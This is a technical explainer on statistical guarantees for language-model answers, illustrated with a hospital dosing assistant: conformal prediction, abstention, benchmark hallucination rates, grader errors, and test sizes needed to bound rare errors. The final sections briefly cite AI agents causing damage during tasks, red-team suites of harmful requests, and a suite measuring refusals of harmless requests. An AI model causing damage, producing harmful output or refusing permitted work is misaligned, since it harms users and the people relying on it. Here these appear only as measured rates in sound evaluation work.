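With 20 samples from the smaller model, 90% coverage is impossible even if the filter removes nothing. With five samples and a filter that may miss 10% of the time, the guaranteed coverage is about 74%, because the bound on miscoverage is $0.178 + 0.822 \times 0.1 \approx 0.26$.

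Some earlier methods assumed that every set of samples contained a correct answer, or dropped the calibration cases where none did. Their guarantee then covers only questions on which sampling succeeds, and nobody can identify them in advance. MiRD keeps all the cases by scoring the reference answer even if the model never sampled it. This requires the extra assumption that the scores of reference answers in calibration are exchangeable with those of the best correct samples in use. The method is simpler to justify for the score used in the experiments, because a failed case receives the highest possible score, which can only raise the threshold and enlarge the sets.

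The results here also depend heavily on the grader. When the researchers judged answers by sentence similarity instead, the failure rate with five samples from the smaller model ranged from 1.1% to 13.5%, depending on how similar an answer had to be to count as correct.

### Removing doubtful claims

For longer text, the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns one answer, with claims removed until the rest meets a target. A language model splits the answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five further samples. For each calibration answer, a person marks the false claims, and a program finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is correct. The system takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these thresholds, as before, and deletes every claim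 in a new answer that scores below it. By the same rank argument, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the shortened answers contain no false claim.

Suppose a report on a patient's medicines makes four claims, which appear in 5, 5, 3 and 1 of the further samples, and only the third is false. The lowest safe threshold for this report is just above 3. It removes the false claim but also the fourth, which is true.

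Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-checked answers from each of three datasets. Only about 25% of its biographies were free of false claims. With a target of 80%, the method raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. It cut one paragraph about a Romanian politician's party, campaigns and historical writing to two sentences giving his dates, nationality and occupation. Answers to Google search questions needed less pruning. Removing a quarter of their claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

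The guarantee was checked by repeatedly calibrating on half of each dataset and testing on the other half. The results matched the target on average, but their standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. With only 25 calibration cases, the method can't support any target above 96%.

An answer with no claims left counts as correct. If a system returns 30 empty answers out of 100, and 14 of the other 70 contain an error, its score is 86%, but only 80% of its nonempty answers are correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of nonempty answers and their accuracy separately in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026). They tested systems that answer from supplied reference text and found that strict targets often left little useful content. Small models that check whether the reference text entails a claim removed errors at least as well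 as confidence scores from large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Removing claims one at a time also ignores how they depend on each other. If the assistant deletes "the patient's kidney function is severely reduced" but keeps "so the dose should be halved", the reader can no longer check the conclusion. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining steps to form a coherent argument. The method uses a graph showing which claims follow from others, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that the true graph may be unavailable in practice. Neither approach counts an omission as an error, so a report that drops a true warning about a drug interaction still passes.

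### Abstaining with a bounded error rate

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, keep or withhold the whole answer. They use conformal risk control, a generalization by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues that bounds the average of a loss instead of a miss rate. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never increase as the threshold rises. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the calibration cases at confidence threshold $\lambda$. The system uses the lowest threshold for which

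$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term allows for the new case, whose loss is at most 1. With 500 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the procedure so that one calibration set can also tune the similarity threshold used in grading.

If $1/(n+1)$ exceeds $\alpha$, no threshold satisfies the condition, so the system must always abstain. In the experiments, with a target of 5%, the system abstained on every test question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions. It began to answer with 20, for which $1/21$ is about 4.8%.

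The researchers tested Gemini Pro on trivia and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere. They compared two confidence scores. One is the probability of the answer, and the other is the model's estimate of how many of ten further samples match it. These are the average results with the largest calibration sets, of 800 and 3,200 questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

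| Questions | Target | Confidence score | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10% | Matching samples | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
| Trivia | 10% | Probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Matching samples | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 10% |

Every row meets its target, but the target applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstained. On trivia, up to one in five of the answers users received were wrong. Bounding the error rate among answered questions directly is harder, because it can rise when a higher threshold withholds correct answers, and conformal risk control then no longer applies.

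Both scores met the target on Temporal Sequences, but the system withheld about half as many answers with the better one. With a third score, a plain count of matching samples, the system abstained on every trivia question once it had 300 calibration cases, probably because too many wrong answers matched all ten samples.

Grading the answers adds more uncertainty. A language model graded them on Temporal Sequences, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated from 100 hand-checked examples that this could understate the error rate by up to 5 percentage points, which is as large as the target error rate.

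### An average over cases

Conformal guarantees hold on average over the cases a system receives. Suppose that 90% of questions to the dosing assistant concern common drugs and 10% concern rare ones. If its sets contain the correct dose for 95% of the common-drug questions and 45% of the rare-drug ones, its coverage is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

The guarantee holds, although the sets for rare drugs are wrong more often than right.

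Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) reports results for a standard sampling method with no conformal guarantee, used for German-to-English translation. The method picked a set of candidate words at each step. Overall, 92% of these sets contained the correct word, but when the sets were sorted into bins, only 25% of those in the worst bin did.

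It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage for every patient, given that patient's exact age, weight, kidney function and history. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can do this usefully without further assumptions. In outline, the argument is that if exact details never repeat, the calibration data contain no patient identical to the new one. If the correct dose were different for a tiny group of patients around this one, the calibration data would almost certainly include none of them and so would look the same. The method would then produce the same set, yet the set must contain the correct dose 90% of the time in both cases. Since the altered dose could be anything, each possible dose must be in the set with a probability of about 90%.

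Despite this result, a model can make good predictions for individual patients if similar patients need similar doses, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

The developer can guarantee coverage for groups instead of individuals by sorting the calibration cases into groups, such as common and rare drugs, and computing a separate threshold for each. Every group then has 90% coverage, though this is still an average within the group, and the assistant offers more doses for rare drugs. But each group needs enough calibration cases. With 50 cases on rare drugs, the coverage in that group would vary by about 4 percentage points between calibration sets. Ten classes of drug, five age ranges and four levels of kidney function make 200 groups, which need 10,000 graded cases even at 50 each.

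Another reply is to weight the calibration cases. If the developer knows how the mix of questions in use differs from the mix in calibration, each case gets a weight $w_i$ equal to its type's share in use divided by its share in calibration. The threshold is then the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,V_i \le q} w_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_i w_i} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $V_i$ is the score of calibration case $i$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new case. Suppose that a specialist hospital asks about rare drugs half the time instead of 10%. With the old threshold, coverage falls to 70%, although the assistant is no worse on either type of question. Weights of 5 for rare drugs and 0.56 for common ones restore the average to 90%. The price is precision, because 500 cases with these weights are worth only about 180 equally weighted ones.

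Weights can also depend on how similar each calibration case is to the new one, which makes the guarantee more specific to the individual case but weaker. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that a method of this kind fell short of its 90% target by up to 8% in translation, probably because the data had drifted.

### What breaks exchangeability

The simplest way to lose the guarantee is for the mix of questions to change. Chen and colleagues found that claim removal missed its targets under such shifts and when distracting material was present. Weighting the calibration cases can correct for a known change in the questions, but not for a change in their correct answers. If a new guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug, the old calibration cases give the wrong threshold however they are weighted.

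Dependence between cases also breaks exchangeability. Quach and colleagues exclude conversations from their guarantee because each prompt depends on the previous ones. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023), which applies conformal prediction to choosing each next word, notes that dependence can lower the guaranteed coverage by an amount that is hard to know or bound.

Even a change that leaves the questions and the trained model alone can do a lot of damage. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the temperature and the quantization, meaning the numerical precision with which the computer stores the model. They tested eight small models in 12 configurations. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, they ran the models at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%:

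| Calibration | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Same configuration as in use | 90.2% |
| Other configurations, average | 63.9% |
| Other configurations, worst | 50.8% |

For example, if three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the third has a probability of 0.19 at a temperature of 2 but only 0.02 at 0.5. A threshold of 0.15 set at the higher temperature would keep the third option there but drop it at the lower temperature, even if it is correct. The size of the effect differed between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target, so a developer can't apply one standard correction.

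Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately in each configuration and applying the largest threshold if the one in use is unknown. The largest threshold guarantees coverage in every configuration tested, but makes the sets larger. It does not guarantee coverage in a configuration that nobody tested, such as a new version of the model. If a vendor updates the dosing assistant without telling the hospitals, their guarantee lapses and they see no sign of it.

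Developers can also break exchangeability by using the calibration data twice. Suppose a developer tries 50 prompts on the 500 cases, keeps the one with the smallest sets, and sets the threshold on the same cases. The chosen prompt probably suits these cases better than new ones, so the threshold is too low. The developer needs fresh cases for the final threshold, or a multiple-testing correction like the one Quach and colleagues use. The same problem arises if the calibration questions enter a later model's training data.

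### What monitoring can detect

A hospital can detect some changes without grading any answers by tracking the mix of questions, the distribution of confidence scores, the size of the answer sets and the abstention rate, and comparing them with their values during calibration. If the average set shrinks from three doses to one, the vendor may have changed the model or its temperature. These checks can't detect a new guideline that halves the recommended dose, because the questions and the model's scores would stay the same.

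Detecting a fall in coverage requires checking cases against the correct answer. If a pharmacist checks 200 random prediction sets a month and coverage is 90%, about 20 sets will miss the correct dose, with a standard deviation of about 4. If coverage fell to 64%, there would be about 72 misses, which would be obvious immediately. If it fell to 87%, there would be about 26, which could easily be chance, so the hospital would need several months of checks to notice the change.

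A system can also adjust itself as the grades arrive. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the working value $\alpha_t$ changes after each case $t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore balances nine successes, and the long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of cases, even if they are not exchangeable. But this rate is an average over time, so it can exceed 10% in the week after a model update if later weeks are better. The method also requires the correct answer after every case, and if a hospital had a pharmacist determine every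 dose to provide those answers, it would have little need for the assistant.

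## What a benchmark score says about errors

Before the hospitals test a dosing assistant themselves, most of the error figures they see will come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, two well-known benchmarks of factual accuracy, ask short questions and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Their headline scores don't directly give the chance that an answer is wrong.

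### Two benchmarks of factual recall

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024. Each question has a single short answer that should not change over time. SimpleQA includes a question only if two people independently arrived at the same answer, and it uses a language model to grade the replies.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

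Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives three scores for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A hallucination rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it didn't give a correct one, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

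### Converting the scores

Let $a$ be the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate. Ignoring partial answers,

$$\text{error rate} = (1-a)h, \qquad \text{wrong among answers given} = \frac{(1-a)h}{a + (1-a)h}$$

A model with $a = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$ gives wrong answers to 5% of questions, and 9% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with $a = 0.6$ and $h = 0.6$ gives wrong answers to 24% of questions, and 29% of its answers are wrong. The second model has higher accuracy, but its answers are much less reliable.

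The error rate also equals $a - N$, where $N$ is the net score. If only $N$ and $h$ are available, the accuracy is $(N+h)/(1+h)$. The table below applies these formulas to version 1.1 results from the benchmark page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and the accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated. Rounding in the published scores makes the last two columns uncertain by up to about one percentage point.

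| Model (effort setting) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, all questions | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Argon, but it also gives nearly six times as many wrong answers. Which is better depends on the penalty $L$ for an error. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, which is calculated with $L = 1$. It stays ahead until $L$ reaches about 3, and Argon is best once $L$ exceeds about 4. When $L$ is above about 23, a system that abstained on every question would score higher than any of the four. The hospitals' penalty of 999 is far higher, so on questions this hard they could not use any of these models without further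 abstention or checking.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort has a hallucination rate of 59% and the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2. Its accuracy is therefore between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which puts its error rate between 12% and 20% of questions. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a lower hallucination rate, 50%, but that doesn't mean it made fewer errors. A model that goes from $a = 0.60$ and $h = 0.50$ to $a = 0.75$ and $h = 0.59$ cuts its error rate from 20% to 15%, even though it guesses on a larger share of the questions it can't answer.

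The same formulas apply to SimpleQA. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was correct on 71% of questions and wrong on 28%, so its hallucination rate by this definition was about 97%. Checking two answers for consistency reduced the hallucination rate to 23%, and the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 28% to 13%.

### Effort settings and versions

A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it was run. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, so an article that omits the setting can be wrong by a factor of almost three. The entries for Fable 5.2 describe a setup with a fallback model, so a hospital using Fable alone may get different results.

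When two models are scored on different versions of a benchmark, the difference between their scores reflects changes in the test as well as in the model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy listed for the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 67%, and Fable 5.2 scored 79% on version 1.1. Some of that 12-point difference may come from the test, because removing easy questions lowers scores and correcting faulty ones raises them.

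Results within one version are easier to interpret. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was no less accurate. But a low rate alone is weak evidence of quality, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. The lowest rate on that version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

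### What developers report

Developers publish system cards with new models, which describe their safety and capability tests. Their error rates are hard to compare with benchmark scores because developers choose their own questions and graders. For the GPT-5 card in August 2025, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access check the claims in each response. It reported that 4.8% of responses from the reasoning version contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3. When people checked a sample of the claims, they agreed with the grader only 75% of the time. OpenAI attributed many of the disagreements to errors the people had missed, but the 4.8% figure is still approximate.

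A developer's measure can also move in the opposite direction from an outside one. *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports Google's claim that Carbon makes about half as many fabricated, unsupported statements as Argon. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon's error rate is about twice Argon's. Both can be true, because a model may make fewer false claims about its own work while guessing more often at obscure facts. The hospitals would need to know which behavior matters more for questions about doses.

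### Wrong reference answers

If a share $e$ of the reference answers is wrong, a perfect model still loses those points. For a model with a true error rate $r$ that answers every question and never happens to match a wrong reference, the measured error rate is

$$e + (1-e)r$$

Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, investigated the answers that didn't match the benchmark's, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty. With $e = 0.03$, a model that errs on 1% of questions has a measured error rate of 4.0%, and one that errs on 0.1% has a measured rate of 3.1%. A tenfold difference in reliability therefore changes the score by only about 0.9 percentage points. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions chosen partly to remove such errors.

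Older benchmarks have similar problems. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions in 2024 and estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contained an error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues proposed "platinum benchmarks", which people check carefully enough that nearly every remaining failure is the model's mistake. They revised parts of 15 existing benchmarks by inspecting the questions on which leading models disagreed with the reference answer. After this cleaning, leading models still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary math word problems. The original label errors had hidden those failures, because a developer who saw a score of 97% could attribute the other 3% to bad labels.

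This cleaning method can miss a reference error that all the models share. If every model gives the same outdated maximum dose as the reference, nobody inspects the question and every model gets credit for a wrong answer.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers appear in a model's training data. The data is supposed to contain the facts that a factual benchmark tests, but copies of the questions repeat those facts too often. A fact that appeared once on an obscure page may appear hundreds of times after people copy the benchmark across the web, so the model learns it much better than similar facts that nobody put in a test. The score then overstates how well the model knows those untested facts.

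One way to detect this is to write new questions of the same type. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 grade-school math problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little difference.

Artificial Analysis keeps many of its questions private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the public ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems, because version 1.1 had dropped the questions that were public before, and few models could have trained on the newly public ones. The comparison does show that the two sets were about equally hard at launch, so a gap in later models' scores would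 be a sign of contamination.

### Hard questions and open-ended work

Benchmarks use difficult questions because easy ones don't separate good models from each other. SimpleQA checked its questions against OpenAI's own models and replaced those that the models always answered correctly. Artificial Analysis likewise removes questions that most models get right. A 12% error rate on the remaining questions therefore doesn't estimate the error rate on everyday ones. If 2% of a hospital's questions were that hard, and the model erred on 12% of those and 0.1% of the others, its overall error rate would be about 0.34%. The overall rate could also be well above 12% if nurses leave out patient details that the answers depend on.

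Selecting difficult questions also increases the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 questions, of which 1% have a wrong reference, and keeps only those that a model appears to miss. If the model correctly answers 95% of the 9,900 questions with correct references, 495 of them remain. The model also appears to miss all 100 questions with wrong references, so these make up 17% of the final benchmark. References need to be checked after this selection, even if they were checked before, because a few remaining errors will make up a much larger share of the smaller set. Artificial Analysis generated the original AA-Omniscience questions with an automated agent based on a language model, so human checks of the surviving questions are especially important.

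Short questions also miss errors that occur in longer work. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a test of answering questions about software, because it more often omitted key facts. Omissions like these can't be detected with questions that need only one date or name as an answer. Artificial Analysis also runs Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal documents with 120 private tasks. In version 1.1, three judges compare each document with its sources, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This scoring is closer to how a client would judge the work, but it depends even more on the judges.

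### When graders make errors

Suppose the dosing assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 (1%) are wrong. An automated grader catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 2% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 2.9% of the answers as errors, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of those flags are false. It classifies 97.9% of the answers correctly, so a developer who looked only at its overall agreement with people would probably accept it.

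Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. If the grader flags a share $q$ of all answers, a share $s$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of correct ones, the true error rate is

$$r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In this example, the correction gives $(0.0288 - 0.02)/(0.90 - 0.02) = 0.01$, the true error rate. But the result depends heavily on $f$. If the grader actually flags 1.5% of correct answers but the developer assumes 2%, the corrected error rate is 0.44%, less than half the true rate. A developer who takes $s$ and $f$ from a test on other questions, or on another model's answers, can easily make an error of this size.

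### Correcting the grader with a human-labeled sample

A more robust method is to have people grade a random sample of the same answers. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Let $g$ be 1 if the grader flags an answer, $y$ be 1 if a person finds it wrong, $N$ the number of answers that only the grader sees, and $n$ the number that both grade. The estimate is

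$$\hat r = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \lambda g_j)$$

The first term uses the grader's verdicts on the large set, and the second corrects them with the human sample. For any fixed $\lambda$, the grader's bias cancels on average, even if $s$ and $f$ are unknown, provided that the sample is random and the human verdicts are right.

Suppose the grader flags 2.88% of 10,000 answers. In a separate sample of 500, it flags 14 and a pharmacist finds 5 errors. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated error rate is $2.88\% + (5-14)/500 = 1.08\%$.

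Removing the bias may not make the estimate more precise. With the grader above, the standard error is 0.66 percentage points for $\lambda = 1$, but 0.44 for $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the grader and uses only the pharmacist's 500 verdicts. At $\lambda = 1$, the grader's false flags add more noise than the extra answers remove. The best value of $\lambda$ is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 0.38. A grader this accurate therefore saves little human work when real errors are rare.

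The pharmacist may do better to check all 288 flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. The flagged answers include 90 of the 100 errors. The other 10 are spread among 9,712 answers, so a sample of 500 would most likely contain none of them.

### How grader errors distort comparisons

Graders also provide the verdicts that researchers use to compare confidence methods. Let $m$ be the share of passed answers that are wrong, and $k$ the share of flagged answers that are correct. If the grader's errors are unrelated to confidence, the measured AUROC satisfies

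$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-m-k)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

For the grader above, $m$ is 0.001 and $k$ is 0.69, so the factor is about 0.31. An excellent confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.62, and a mediocre one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would appear to have 0.56. The order stays the same, but the better score falls further, which shrinks the gap from 0.20 to about 0.06.

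The ranking of methods can change when the grader's errors are related to confidence, as Santilli and colleagues found with graders that penalize long answers. Such errors can also lower a good method's score, because a model that states high confidence in correct answers appears overconfident if the grader marks them wrong.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, October 2026) measured this effect using four Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 100 trivia questions and 200 questions from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. People graded every answer, and so did automatic graders based on exact matching, word overlap, similarity of meaning, or a language model. Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven confidence methods by AUROC under each automatic grader and compared these rankings with the ranking from human grades.

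They sorted the graders by F1, a score that combines the share of correct answers a grader accepts with the share of its accepted answers that are correct. For Llama 8B on trivia, stated confidence was the best method under human grading, with an AUROC of 0.92. Graders with an F1 above 0.7 lowered that AUROC by 0.11 on average, and those with an F1 between 0.3 and 0.7 lowered it by 0.22. For Qwen 7B on the same questions, the entropy of the sampled answers ranked last under human grading, with an AUROC of 0.67. Using the worst graders raised its AUROC by 0.29 on average and usually moved it to first place.

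Graders with nearly the same F1, even a high one between 0.8 and 0.9, differed considerably in how closely their rankings of confidence methods matched the human ranking. The match depended on whether a grader's mistakes fell on answers with high or low confidence, which F1 doesn't measure. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking on a small sample whether a grader ranks the methods as people do.

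The experiment has limits. Each combination of model and question set had only 100 graded answers, so small differences in AUROC could be due to chance, although resampling the questions gave similar patterns. For most combinations, only one person graded the answers. On the two sets with a second grader, agreement beyond chance was 0.88 for trivia and 0.75 for ambiguous questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models are small, and all the answers are short.

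The problem they describe affects much of the research on confidence. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 in conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of these, 61 used automated graders, and only 14 of the 61 checked the graders against people. A developer who relies on papers that skip this check to choose between two confidence methods could pick the worse one. Ilia and Aziz found that a fairly small number of human verdicts was enough to tell good graders from bad ones, so the hospitals could check a grader on their own questions before relying on it.

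## How much testing a low error rate requires

The hospitals want a wrong dose to reach a nurse in at most 1 of every 10,000 questions. Suppose they test the assistant on their own questions, a pharmacist who never misses an error grades the answers, and every answer is right. The true error rate could still be too high, because rare errors may not occur in a short test.

### What an error-free test rules out

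If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ answers are all right is $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound $U$ is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand examined this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

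After 1,000 correct answers the bound is 0.3%, so the hospitals could still get 3,000 wrong doses a year. Very short tests rule out little. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), AI agents carried out business-software tasks, many of them eight times. When an agent did no damage in eight runs of a task, the 95% interval for its damage rate on that task still reaches 37%.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of correct answers needed to rule out a given error rate. A longer test can tolerate a few errors. The tester then needs the smallest $n$ at which finding $k$ errors or fewer has a probability of at most 5%:

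$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \le 0.05$$

| Errors found | Answers needed to rule out 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

The hospitals need 29,956 graded answers without an error for the dosing assistant. At five minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need about 2,500 hours to grade them. If one answer is wrong, the number of answers required rises by 58%.

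The tester must decide in advance how many errors to allow. Suppose the hospitals plan for 29,956 answers, find one error, and extend the test to 47,437 answers in the hope of finding no more. An assistant that errs on exactly 1 in 10,000 questions passes the first stage 5% of the time and the extension another 2.6%, so the full procedure wrongly passes it 7.6% of the time.

Like the shorter test described earlier, a test that requires zero errors on 29,956 questions rejects good systems. An assistant that errs on only 1 in 20,000 questions has a 22% chance of passing.

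The bound applies to the overall error rate across all questions. If 1% of them concern chemotherapy, the test contains about 300 such questions, and finding no errors among them rules out only an error rate above 1% on chemotherapy questions.

Setting a separate limit for each type of error increases the number of answers needed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) does this for critical errors, such as a wrong amount or currency, and divides the permitted 5% among them. If the hospitals did the same for the drug, dose, interval and patient, each would get 1.25%, and the test would need about 43,800 answers.

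### How far a clean result should change beliefs

A 95% bound describes the test and does not give the probability that the assistant is safe, because that also depends on what the hospitals believed beforehand. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far such beliefs should shift when red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful output from a model, find none.

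Suppose a model's error rate is either $p$ or some fraction $r$ of $p$. After $n$ clean trials, the odds in favor of the higher rate change by the factor

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

The exponent is the difference between the numbers of errors expected at the two rates. In 520 trials, the expected numbers are 5.2 at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%. For someone who found both rates equally plausible, a clean result should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 7%. The same result is weaker evidence when errors are rarer. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the expected numbers are 0.52 and 0.26, so a clean result is likely either way and the probability falls only to 44%.

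Kaur gives the number of clean trials needed for different purposes, with $r = 0.5$:

| Purpose | $p$ = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Rule out the higher rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How sure the hospitals should be before approving an assistant depends on how much harm each wrong decision would do. If approving a bad assistant would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a good one, they should approve it only when the odds that it is bad are below 1 to 100. Suppose a bad assistant has an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a good one 1 in 20,000. Starting from even odds, the hospitals would need to see 92,097 correct answers in a row.

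When errors are rare, a single failure can be stronger evidence about the error rate than a clean result. If a model's error rate is either 0.001% or 0.0005%, a clean result in 520 trials barely changes the odds between the two, while one error nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, even a test with one error favors the lower rate, because we would expect more than one error at either rate.

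### False reassurance and eight test suites

Kaur also tabulates how often a model with a given error rate would pass a test without a single error:

| True error rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

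The first column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second matches the size of the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur audited. Seven of those eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the error rate of one. If a new model halves the rate of harmful output from 1% to 0.5%, the suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

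The audit assumes these harm rates, so it assesses only the size of the suites. It also treats the suites as more alike than they are, since one measures whether models refuse harmless requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur's formulas also apply to factual errors, because they require only independent trials with two possible outcomes, but the typical error rates differ. Leading models answer several percent of hard factual questions incorrectly, so an error-free test is unlikely. Error-free tests become relevant once abstention and checking have removed most errors.

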